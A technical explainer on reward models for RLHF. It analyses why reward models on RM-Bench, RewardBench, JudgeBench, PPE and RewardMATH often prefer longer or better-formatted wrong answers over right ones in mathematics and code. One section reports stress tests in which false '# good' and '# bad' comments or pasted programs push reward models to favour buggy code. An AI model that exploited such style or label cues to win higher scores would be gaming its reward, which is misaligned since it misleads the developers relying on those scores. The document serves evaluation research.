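# Why reward models score near or below chance on mathematics and code, and what that means for RLHF

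## Reward models, preference pairs and what counts as chance

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers use the scores to train language models or to choose among a language model's answers, so better answers should score higher. In mathematics and programming, the reward models of 2024 often failed at this. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 of them on pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. On mathematics problems where the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted, the model with the best overall result, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored the right answer higher only 28% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

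Some newer models do much better. According to *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), a family of reward models trained on 26 million curated comparisons has the best resistance to length and formatting on the same benchmark. But a 9-billion-parameter reward model that Wang and colleagues trained themselves on about 75,000 open comparisons, without correcting for style, got only 42% on pairs of this kind across all subjects.

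### How a reward model learns from preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brought reward models into wide use. It starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. People compare responses and say which they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to those judgements. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its responses score higher with the reward model.

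*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses yields six comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, the better labelled "chosen" and the worse "rejected". To make the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues removed the last layer of a language model with 6 billion parameters and trained the model to output a single number. In the last step, the policy wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model scored them. A penalty that grew as the policy moved away from its starting point limited the harm from optimizing an imperfect score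 too much.

The fitting step rests on a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p, and sets the probability that a judge picks item i over item j at p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows, writing each strength as e to the power of a score r, and dividing top and bottom by the chosen item's strength, turns this into

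P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training then looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the model gives the chosen response a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the gap is −1, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Each training step changes the model's parameters to widen the gap in favour of the chosen response, and the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on that change.

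The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as scores of 2 and 1, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another response's score. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

This formula contains only two scores and a label, with no term for correctness. The loss falls when the model learns any feature that separates chosen responses from rejected ones. If labellers can spot right answers and prefer them, correctness will be one such feature. Length may well be another. In open preference datasets, the longer response is chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs, according to earlier measurements that Wang and colleagues cite, and reward models trained on such data turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward.

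A reward model that measures only the length of a response can still reduce its loss if labellers chose the longer response in 60% of the training pairs. The loss is lowest when the model scores the longer response 0.41 higher, the gap at which the formula gives a probability of 0.60. The average loss then drops from 0.693 to 0.673, and the model ranks 60% of the pairs as the labellers did. On a test where the right answer is always the shorter one, the same model gets every pair wrong. Real reward models learn many features, including some correctness signal (the part of a reward that depends on whether the answer is right), so they rarely fail this completely.

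Lambert points out that developers can apply the Bradley–Terry loss to pairs in which the chosen response is a correct solution and the rejected one is incorrect. The loss itself is therefore not the defect. What the model learns depends on the labels, which in the classic recipe tracked general quality. Nearly half of InstructGPT's prompts were for open-ended generation and another 11% were for brainstorming. Ouyang and colleagues list ten categories of use, and neither mathematics nor code is among them.

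### Kinds of reward

InstructGPT's reward model and the Skywork model are both scalar reward models, which output a number without writing any reasoning. They are usually built by adding one small layer to a language model, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a score. They take little compute to run because they need only one pass over the text.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. A DPO model can nevertheless serve as a reward model, because its training implies a reward for every response:

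r = β log(π(response) / π_ref(response)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Here π is the probability that the trained model gives to the response, π_ref is the probability under the reference model from which training started, and β is a constant. The last term cancels when the two responses answer the same prompt. A response scores high if training made it more probable. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, and used this implicit reward to rank DPO models alongside scalar reward models.

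A reasoning judge writes out an analysis before it scores or compares responses. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, classes judges that write critiques as "generative" reward models. Such a judge may be a general-purpose language model with suitable instructions. One early prompt, which Lambert reprints, asks for a short explanation, then a verdict of A, B or a tie, and tells the judge not to let the length of the responses influence its evaluation.

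A verifier is a model or program that checks whether an answer is correct, though Wu notes that the term is sometimes another name for a reward model. Developers typically train verifier models on single answers labeled right or wrong, and the models output a probability that an answer is correct. Some of these models assess each step of a solution separately.

A verifiable reward comes from a check and needs no learned model. In Lambert's mathematics example, the problem is to find the sum of the primes below 20. A short script extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the check runs unit tests, which call the submitted function on known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected results. Some setups give partial credit for passing some tests.

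Best-of-N uses any of these scores without training the policy. The policy generates N responses, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. When N is two and exactly one response is right, the chance of keeping the right one is the reward model's accuracy on pairs of that sort. With more candidates the connection is looser, though there is some evidence that it still holds. *Aletheia* (2026), which tests code verifiers as best-of-N selectors, found that the trends in its experiments agreed with those on two benchmarks of preference pairs, one of them RM-Bench.

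### What chance means in a two-way test

The standard measure of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher, regardless of the size of the gap. Liu and colleagues give an example with three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave 4.48 to the correct explanation, 4.47 to a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong explanation. Pairwise accuracy counts the first comparison, between the correct explanation and the copy, as a full success and the comparison with the longer version as a full failure. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that the correct explanation is preferred is just over 50% in the first comparison and about 46% in the second.

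Random scoring gives 50% accuracy on preference pairs, because either response is equally likely to score higher. At that level, knowing which response scored higher doesn't help predict which one is labeled better.

An accuracy of 28% is a different matter. Someone who knew the model's record on such pairs could bet on the lower-scoring response and be right 72% of the time. The scores do carry information, with the wrong sign. For a system that keeps or reinforces whatever scores highest, this is worse than noise, since noise would at least favour the right answer half the time. (Theorists express the same idea with Youden's J, the rate at which correct answers earn a reward minus the rate at which wrong ones do, which falls below zero when the reward points the wrong way.)

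Inverting the scores would not solve the problem. On mathematics pairs where the right answer was the more elaborate one, the same Skywork model was right 88% of the time, and inverting its scores would cut that to 12%. The scores on these pairs closely track style, so the model's accuracy depends on which answer is more elaborate.

For the same reason, an average near 50% needs careful interpretation. A scorer that always prefers the more elaborate response gets exactly 50% on a test where the right answer is the more elaborate one in half the pairs, even though its choices are not random. The pattern shows only when accuracy is reported separately for each half, as 100% where the right answer is more elaborate and 0% where it is plainer.

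A reward model's score can also differ from 50% because of sampling error. RM-Bench has 529 mathematics problems and 228 code problems. If each problem supplied one comparison, random scoring would fall within about 4 points of 50% on mathematics, and within 6 or 7 points on code, 95% of the time. The benchmark makes several comparisons per problem, which should narrow these ranges somewhat. A code score of 54% is therefore hard to distinguish from guessing, but a mathematics score of 28% is too low to be plausibly explained by chance.

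Ties can also lower a score below 50%, even when the model's judgement is not inverted. Liu and colleagues count a success only when the chosen response scores strictly higher. A judge that scores in whole numbers from one to ten will often give both responses the same score, and every such tie counts as a failure. *Themis* (2026), a study of reward models for code, reports that such coarse scoring can make generative reward models unusable for comparing how readable or secure two programs are. It therefore helps to know how often a model gave tied scores before interpreting a low result as inverted judgement.

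### Why mathematics and code make a clean test

For most preference data, nobody can verify that the chosen response is better. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a reward model trained on labellers' choices predicted those same labellers' choices 72% of the time. On such data, 72% may be close to the best possible accuracy, and when the model disagrees with a label, the label could be wrong.

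An answer key or a set of unit tests can verify which of two answers is better. Lambert and colleagues argue that a good reward model should then choose the better answer 100% of the time. Guessing would give a score of 50%, and any shortfall from 100% is due to mistakes by the reward model or, occasionally, a faulty key.

Liu and colleagues built their pairs by having one language model, GPT-4o, answer each question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. They checked the mathematics against known answers and ran the code through unit tests, then kept one correct and one incorrect response to each question. They dropped questions for which GPT-4o gave only correct or only incorrect answers. Using one model for both responses removes a clue present in earlier benchmarks, where the better response often came from a stronger model and the worse one from a weaker model.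 A reward model could do well on those benchmarks by recognising the stronger model's style.

The responses in these pairs can look very alike. One coding task is to write a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The correct response treats halves as a special case. The incorrect one calls Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds 14.5 to 14, and one version falsely claims that this function meets the requirement. One mathematics problem is to find the values of x for which tan(arccos(x²)) is defined. The tangent is undefined at π/2, and arccos(x²) equals π/2 when x is 0, so the answer is every number from −1 to 1 except 0. The incorrect response follows the same steps in the same tone but excludes the wrong point and keeps 0. A reader who skims for fluency and structure will struggle to tell the responses apart,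 but testing the input 14.5 or checking the answer key shows which is correct.

The check covers only correctness. A solution that reaches the right number by a faulty argument still counts as right, and unit tests catch only the errors that their inputs expose. A program can also pass every test and still be hard to maintain or easy to attack. *Themis* finds that most existing scalar reward models score close to random on those qualities, but the labels for them depend on a judgement of quality that unit tests for correct output cannot provide.

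## The RM-Bench results: average and hard accuracy in maths and code

RM-Bench takes its mathematics questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and its code questions from HumanEvalPack, a set of programming tasks. Liu and colleagues obtained a correct and an incorrect GPT-4o answer to each of the 529 mathematics and 228 code questions, then varied the style of the answers.

By default, GPT-4o writes long answers with headings, lists and bold type in Markdown, a simple formatting language. Liu and colleagues told it to remove the Markdown without altering the content, and then to summarise the plain text. Every answer, right or wrong, therefore exists in a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with Markdown. Each version of the right answer goes up against each version of the wrong one, which makes nine comparisons per question:

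| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy are each the average of the three cells with that label, and average accuracy covers all nine. The labels describe difficulty for a reward model that favours long, formatted text, a bias that raises accuracy in the Easy cells and lowers it in the Hard cells. A reward model that responded only to content would do equally well in all three groups.

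The styles differ in length much more in some subjects than in others. In RM-Bench's chat questions, a concise right answer averages 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the most elaborate version, in Markdown, averages 423. The averages are 319 and 720 in mathematics, and 503 and 664 in code, where even a concise answer has to contain the program. Markdown answers in code are only about a third longer than concise ones, which leaves less room for length bias. Within any one style, right and wrong answers in mathematics and code differ in average length by at most 3%, so a reward model can hardly earn a good Normal score in these subjects from length alone.

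### What was near chance and what was below it

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model overall, had the following accuracy, in per cent:

| Subject | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 60.6 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 | 54.5 |
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 | 69.5 |

Liu and colleagues' abstract gives the best models "an average performance of only 46.6%", which is below chance. This figure is easy to misquote because it is the Skywork model's Hard accuracy, averaged over four subjects. The model's accuracy over all nine cells was 70.1%. One of the subjects is safety, where the model has to tell harmful responses from harmless ones and needless refusals from helpful answers. It did so well there, even in the Hard cells, that including safety raises the Hard average considerably. The Hard average over mathematics, code and chat alone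 is 31%.

Liu and colleagues also write that average accuracy in mathematics and code struggles to exceed 50%. This is a fair description of the code results, where the 20 highest-ranked models averaged between 50% and 59% and only two exceeded 57%, roughly the point at which guessing becomes an unlikely explanation. In mathematics the range was 51% to 71%, and 17 of the 20 scored above 56%, which is poor for a test with an answer key but clearly better than chance. "Near chance" therefore fits average accuracy in code better than in mathematics, and "below chance" applies to the Hard comparisons.

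The mean scores of those 20 models, calculated from the results for each subject, show where mathematics and code differ from chat:

| Subject | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 74.6 | 61.5 | 42.7 | 59.6 |
| Code | 73.7 | 54.7 | 33.5 | 54.0 |
| Chat | 90.9 | 72.3 | 28.8 | 64.0 |

Hard accuracy is lowest in chat. Of the 20 models, 18 scored below 50% on Hard comparisons in chat, 16 in mathematics and all 20 in code. A wrong answer in a better style could beat a right one in any of these subjects, so low Hard accuracy is not unique to mathematics and code.

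Normal accuracy measures how often a model picks the right answer when both answers have the same style. The 20 models scored 72% in chat, 61% in mathematics and 55% in code. The best Normal score in code was 60.5%, lower than the worst one in chat. Part of this difference may come from how Liu and colleagues built the pairs. For chat, they had a language model insert a factual error into a correct answer, and human annotators confirmed the error. The wrong answers in mathematics and code are GPT-4o's own mistakes, and mistakes that one language model makes unprompted may well be hard for another to detect.

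For code, Normal accuracy may also be the more realistic measure. Language models tend to write code answers in a consistent, Markdown-heavy style, so in practice a reward model mostly compares answers that look alike. Liu and colleagues gave this reason for using Normal accuracy for code, while using Hard accuracy for mathematics, when they compared reward models with the language models trained on their scores.

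Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward, which has 340 billion parameters, was designed to keep style apart from correctness by giving each response separate scores for correctness and verbosity. If this worked, right answers would get higher correctness scores than wrong ones at any length. Liu and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other and found that right and wrong answers were clearly separated only in safety. In mathematics and code, their correctness scores overlapped heavily. The plot pools answers to many different questions, so some overlap would appear even if the model ranked every pair correctly. But the pairwise results confirm that the signal was weak, with Normal accuracy of 60% in both subjects. Style affected the model less than most others, and its Hard accuracy was 43% in mathematics and 49% in code.

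### Separating correctness from style

A simple calculation can estimate how much of a reward model's behaviour comes from correctness and how much from style. Suppose that the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's score is the sum of a correctness signal c, a style effect and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The style effect is +s when the right answer is more elaborate, −s when the wrong answer is more elaborate, and zero when the styles match. The reward model ranks the pair correctly whenever the total is positive, so

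Easy accuracy = Φ(c + s)

Normal accuracy = Φ(c)

Hard accuracy = Φ(c − s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

In mathematics, the Skywork model's Easy accuracy of 87.6% means that c + s is 1.15, and its Hard accuracy of 28.4% means that c − s is −0.57. Adding the two and halving gives c = 0.29. Subtracting and halving gives s = 0.86. The same steps for the other subjects give:

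| Subject | c | s | Normal accuracy predicted | Normal accuracy observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.29 | 0.86 | 61.5 | 65.9 |
| Code | 0.10 | 0.60 | 53.9 | 56.9 |
| Chat | 0.60 | 1.02 | 72.6 | 80.0 |

The estimates use only Easy and Hard accuracy, so Normal accuracy can be used to check them. The predictions put the three subjects in the right order but are 3 to 7 points too low, probably because comparisons between different styles are noisier than comparisons within one style. Easy and Hard accuracy each pool three different style contrasts, and a reward model's response to style will vary from question to question. Both add scatter that is absent when the styles match. If the noise is 1.4 times as large in mixed-style comparisons as in same-style ones, the predictions become 65.8% for mathematics, 55.5% for code and 80.0% for chat, all within 1.5 points of the observed scores.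 The factor of 1.4 was chosen to fit those scores, although a single value works for all three subjects. It rescales c and s equally, so their ratio does not change.

Under this model, Hard accuracy drops below 50% whenever s is larger than c. In chat, the Skywork model has a fairly strong correctness signal, but the style effect is stronger. In code, the style effect is weaker than in chat or mathematics, as the small differences in length would suggest, but Hard accuracy is still only 31% because the correctness signal is so weak. The style effect is about 1.7 times the correctness signal in chat, three times in mathematics and six times in code. The ratio for code is very uncertain, because c is less than two standard errors above zero if each question counts as a single comparison.

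In this calculation, eliminating style bias alone, by setting s to zero, would make Hard accuracy equal to Normal accuracy. The Skywork model's Hard accuracy would rise from 28% to 66% in mathematics and from 31% to 57% in code, though the code result would still be not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Average accuracy has a related weakness as a measure of correctness, because it can fall when the style effect grows even if the correctness signal stays the same. A reward model with c = 0.60 and no style effect scores 73% in all nine cells. If s rises to 1.02, Easy accuracy rises to 95%, Hard accuracy falls to 34% and the average falls to 67%. If s is very large, Easy accuracy approaches 100%, Hard accuracy approaches zero and the average approaches 58%. Normal accuracy stays at 73% throughout because the correctness signal doesn't change.

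### The extremes

The results for individual models range from pure style preference to something close to real competence. Here are some instructive cases, with c and s calculated as above:

| Model and subject | Easy | Normal | Hard | c | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tulu-v2.5-13b-chatbot-arena-2023-rm, code | 83.9 | 50.6 | 15.5 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| internlm2-7b-reward, mathematics | 75.5 | 71.6 | 67.0 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
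| internlm2-7b-reward, code | 76.3 | 50.0 | 22.8 | −0.01 | 0.73 |
| tulu-v2.5-dpo-13b-hh-rlhf-60k, mathematics | 38.0 | 50.6 | 64.7 | 0.04 | −0.34 |

The first row shows the most extreme case, a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. In code, it scored the more elaborate answer higher about 84% of the time when the styles differed, whether that answer was right or wrong. When the styles matched, its accuracy was at chance. Its average accuracy was therefore exactly 50.0%, the same as random scoring would give. The results in mathematics were nearly the same, with accuracy of 88.1% when the correct answer was more elaborate, 50.9% when the styles matched and 13.9% when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

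Changing the training method made little difference in code. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models of this kind with DPO models trained on the same preference datasets. When scored against their reference model, the DPO models were more accurate for all four datasets, by 2 to 5 points over the whole benchmark. Their advantage was 8 to 13 points in chat but only 0.5 to 3 points in code, and in mathematics they scored higher for two datasets and lower for the other two. The DPO model trained on the Chatbot Arena votes had a Normal accuracy of 76% in chat and 49% in code.

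The exception to the general failure is internlm2-7b-reward in mathematics. Its accuracy falls only from 75.5% on Easy comparisons to 67.0% on Hard ones, and the two-number model predicts its Normal accuracy almost exactly (71.4%, against 71.6% observed). The 20-billion-parameter version scored similarly on Hard comparisons (67.4%). So a scalar reward model of 2024 could pick out correct mathematics with some reliability, even when the wrong answer was better presented. But the 7-billion-parameter model's skill did not carry over to code, where it scored at chance when the styles matched and 23% on Hard comparisons, so a good score in one technical subject is weak evidence about another. Its Hard accuracy in chat was also low, at 20%.

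The DPO model in the last row of the table shows that a high Hard accuracy can come from style bias. Its Hard accuracy in mathematics is 64.7%, more than twice the Skywork model's and close to that of internlm2-7b-reward, but its Normal accuracy is 50.6%. It tends to choose the plainer answer, the reverse of the usual style bias. That answer is the right one in the Hard comparisons but the wrong one in the Easy comparisons, where the model's accuracy is only 38%.

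Several other models behaved like this. In mathematics, tulu-v2.5-13b-nectar-60k-rm scored 32% on Easy and 64% on Hard. In chat, it scored 75% and 16%, showing the usual bias towards elaborate answers, so the direction of a model's style bias can change with the subject. Liu and colleagues noticed that tulu-v2.5-13b-uf-rm strongly favoured code answers that contained the program without an explanation. In code, it scored 45% on Easy and 56% on Hard.

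Tulu-v2.5-dpo-13b-hh-rlhf-60k and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct have the two highest Hard scores over the whole benchmark, 69.6% and 69.4%, but both have Normal accuracies between 50% and 54% in mathematics and code. Choosing a reward model for these subjects by its overall Hard accuracy would therefore have meant picking one that could barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. High Hard accuracy is good evidence of competence only when Normal and Easy accuracy are also high.

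### How firm the numbers are

GPT-4o wrote every answer in the mathematics and code pairs, which cover only questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This filter kept 228 of the 984 code prompts. The scores therefore measure how well reward models catch one language model's mistakes on questions that were moderately difficult for it. A weaker model's cruder mistakes might be easier to catch, and a stronger model's mistakes might be harder. Liu and colleagues also note that a reward model built on GPT-4o might favour GPT-4o's style, but they tested no such models. They planned to add answers from other language models.

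The rewriting may also have changed the answers' content. In the coding task about rounding halves away from zero, both detailed versions of the wrong answer falsely claim that Python's built-in function rounds this way. The concise version omits that claim, so comparisons between styles can also reflect differences in content. A summary may also omit the step that makes an answer right or wrong. How often such changes occurred is unclear, and they could raise or lower a model's score.

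Sampling error matters most in code, where a standard error of about 3 points makes many of the differences between models meaningless. The Normal accuracies of the top 20 models in code all lie between 50% and 60.5%, and their exact order deserves little weight.

Later re-runs of the same models agree with the original scores in some cases but not in others. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) retested Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B as a baseline for a method of reducing style bias. It got the same averages, 60.6% in mathematics and 54.5% in code, and a Hard accuracy of 47.3% over all subjects, compared with 46.6% originally. But *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a Hard accuracy of 62.8% for internlm2-20b-reward, compared with 50.7% originally, and 56.9% for Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, compared with 50.2%.

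A small part of these gaps may come from how the scores are combined. The original averages give equal weight to the two groups of safety questions, those a model should answer and those it should refuse. According to Wang and colleagues, the benchmark's official scoring code weights the groups by their number of questions. Recalculating the original results this way raises the Hard accuracy of internlm2-20b-reward by only 1.5 points, which leaves more than 10 points unexplained. The re-run scores combine all four subjects, so they cannot be used to tell whether mathematics and code scores changed. Until someone finds the cause, a difference of 5 or 10 points between Hard scores from separate studies is not good evidence that one model is better than another.

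The same overall pattern appears in other test runs. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on open preference data from 2024. Its Easy, Normal and Hard accuracies were 88.7%, 60.6% and 21.4% in mathematics, 73.0%, 52.2% and 29.1% in code, and 90.5%, 73.2% and 29.9% in chat. These are averages over five training runs, and the Hard scores typically varied by about 2 points between runs. Under the two-number model, the correctness signals are 0.21 in mathematics, 0.03 in code and 0.39 in chat, which rank in the same order as the Skywork model's. Reward models trained on better data now score far higher on this benchmark. The two strongest from Liu, Zeng and colleagues reach Hard accuracies of 86.5% and 93.5% over all four subjects.

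## Other benchmarks, and tests that change only the wording or format

Reward models that did badly on RM-Bench often did very well on RewardBench, which has similar problems. Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench earlier in 2024, with 2,985 preference pairs. The mathematics pairs set a correct solution against an incorrect one, and the code pairs set a working program against a buggy one. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of the leading models from RewardBench's public ranking in December 2024. Eight scored above 90% on the mathematics pairs, and seven did on the Python pairs.

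The choice of problems can explain only part of this gap, because the questions in RewardBench and RM-Bench differ much less than the answers do. Both benchmarks draw on MATH and HumanEvalPack, though only RM-Bench filters for moderately difficult questions.

### Why RewardBench scores are so high

Every correct mathematics solution in RewardBench puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one puts it under the header "# Answer". A reward model could rank all these pairs correctly from the notation alone.

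Wu and colleagues swapped the two notations and left the rest of each solution unchanged. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an updated version of the model with the best overall result on RM-Bench, fell from 95% to 73%. A Skywork model with 27 billion parameters fell from 91% to 71%. But internlm2-20b-reward scored 94% before the swap and 95% after it, and the other seven models lost between 2 and 15 points.

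The two-number calculation used for RM-Bench also works here, with the notation in place of style. The smaller Skywork model scored 95% when the notation was a helpful cue and 73% when it was misleading, which implies about 87% with no cue. Its predecessor scored 66% on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs when both answers had the same style. The notation therefore explains some of RewardBench's high scores, but most of the gap between the two tests must have other causes.

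One possible explanation is that people wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, criticise RewardBench because the two kinds of solution look different, with the human ones often skipping steps. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training mathematics models and reward models, notes that the human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed, and suggests that this partly explains scores above 95%. The difference would raise a reward model's score only if the model preferred shorter solutions, which is the opposite of the usual length bias. A model might learn that preference from similar pairs.

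Many reward models may have been trained on similar pairs, or the same ones. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the strongest model reaches 97% on RewardBench's mathematics and code. It attributes this to contamination, because developers often train reward models on PRM800K, the source of the mathematics pairs. Kim and colleagues' project page says that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are wrong. It is unclear how many of RewardBench's pairs inherit these errors, but if many do, a model that judged only correctness could not agree with 97% of the labels.

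### Edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged

For the Python pairs, Wu and colleagues made edits that have no effect when the program runs, so the working program remains the better answer. In one, they added the comment "# bad" to every line of the working program and "# good" to every line of the buggy one. In a milder version, they added "# bad" to every line of both. In a third, they pasted the buggy program after the working one and vice versa. Each original program ends in a return statement, so Python never reaches the pasted code.

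These are the results for six of the ten models, as pairwise accuracy in per cent, with the mathematics results for comparison:

| Model | Maths, unedited | Maths, notation swapped | Python, unedited | "# bad" on both | "# bad" on right, "# good" on wrong | Other program pasted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 95 | 73 | 93 | 93 | 22 | 15 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 98 | 91 | 86 | 89 | 15 | 13 |
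| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 93 | 80 | 96 | 90 | 10 | 47 |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 94 | 95 | 96 | 94 | 56 | 39 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 91 | 71 | 80 | 60 | 39 | 49 |
| Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B | 84 | 79 | 98 | 94 | 63 | 81 |

Adding "# bad" to both programs changed accuracy by 7 points or less for eight of the ten models. Adding comments that called the correct program bad and the incorrect one good pushed eight of the ten below 50%, and one as low as 10%. Both edits add the same amount of text, so the drop in accuracy comes from the false labels. For most of these models, a comment calling a line good or bad affected the score more than the line itself.

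After the programs are pasted in, both responses contain the same two programs in opposite orders, so a model that ignored the order would score about 50%. Five of the ten models scored between 39% and 50%, and three others scored between 13% and 21%. Those lower scores would be expected from a model that judges a response largely by its last program, because the wrong response now ends with the working program.

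Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model in the standard way, on open-ended conversations, and tested it with all 28 edits, each on the pairs to which it applied. Accuracy fell by 20.7 points on the mathematics and code pairs, from 86.6% to 65.9%, compared with 15.3 points on ordinary chat and 9.2 points on safety. Only the code pairs received the false comments and the pasted programs, so these results do not show that reward models are especially fragile in technical subjects.

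A second version of the model was trained with an extra penalty for scoring a paraphrase differently from the original response. Its accuracy on the technical pairs fell by 15.8 points, from 84.9% to 69.1%. It started slightly lower than the first version but finished higher, although neither had training data aimed at code or arithmetic.

### Pairs in which one model wrote both answers

Tan and colleagues' JudgeBench resembles RM-Bench in that GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair, but its tasks are harder. The mathematics comes from competitions such as the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and the coding tasks come from contest sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces. Tan and colleagues used a second language model to confirm the automatic checker's correctness labels and discarded the answers on which the two disagreed. Of the resulting 350 pairs, only 56 are in mathematics and 42 in coding.

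Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, made a much larger test called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They had four language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each answer every question 32 times. They generally kept the questions that a model got right between 10% and 90% of the time, which left about 510 in each of five subjects. For each question, they drew five pairs of one right and one wrong answer, both from the same model. The mathematics questions come from MATH, and the code questions from MBPP-Plus, a set of programming tasks with unit tests.

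A reward model scores each answer separately, so chance is 50% on both tests. Tan and colleagues tested five reward models, and four of them also appear in PPE's results:

| Model | JudgeBench maths | JudgeBench coding | PPE maths | PPE code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 84 | 50 | 63 | 59 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 77 | 50 | 70 | 52 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 66 | 50 | 70 | 58 |
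| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 71 | 50 | 73 | 44 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 64 | 55 | not listed | not listed |

Four models scored exactly 50%, each getting 21 of 42 pairs right. This is not strong evidence of guessing, because with so few pairs a model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. PPE gives much more precise estimates. Its nine reward models scored between 44% and 74% on code, with a mean of 58%, and between 63% and 79% on mathematics, with a mean of 70%.

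The rankings differ between the two tests. The larger Skywork model has the best mathematics score on JudgeBench and the worst on PPE, 21 points lower. Sampling error on 56 pairs is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The tests use different problems and mistakes from different language models, and a reward model's skill evidently doesn't carry over fully from one to the other.

JudgeBench also has scores for language models that compare the two answers directly, but the chance level for these scores is different. Because such judges often favour the answer in a particular position, Tan and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders. They counted a success only if the judge chose the right answer both times, or once with a tie in the other order. Under this rule, a judge that picks one of the two answers at random each time succeeds in 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first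 answer succeeds in none.

Tan and colleagues nevertheless treat 50% as the random baseline. They describe GPT-4o with a simple prompt, which scored 51%, as no better than guessing, and most of the judges trained for the task as significantly below random. Against a 25% baseline, GPT-4o did far better than guessing. The lowest score, 13% for a judge called PandaLM, suggests strong order bias or many ties, and doesn't imply that the judge prefers wrong answers.

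The same rule undermines a comparison between reward models and judges. The larger Skywork reward model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much more capable general-purpose model, both scored 64.3% over all 350 pairs, but the reward model needed only to rank each pair correctly, while Claude had to do so in both orders. If Claude's answer changed with the order in every pair it failed, it was right in 82% of individual comparisons. Its accuracy would equal the reward model's 64.3% only if it was wrong in both orders every time it failed, which is unlikely.

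### One right answer among ten

Kim and colleagues built RewardMATH to address weaknesses in RewardBench. It takes problems from MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and pairs each with one correct solution and nine incorrect ones. The incorrect solutions come from a pool of 14 language models, and GPT-4 rewrote the correct ones, which removes the contrast between human and machine writing. A reward model succeeds on a problem only if it scores the correct solution above all nine others, so chance is 10%.

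*Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the results. The best scalar reward model trained before the benchmark appeared was internlm2-7b-reward with 37.3%, followed by its 20-billion-parameter version with 34.0%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 22.2%. Models that score each step of a solution got between 14% and 20%. Three reward models scored below chance, at 7.3%, 7.0% and 5.0%. With about 500 problems, random scoring would land between roughly 7.4% and 12.6% in 95% of cases, so 7.3% and 7.0% are only marginally below chance, and 5.0% is clearly below it.

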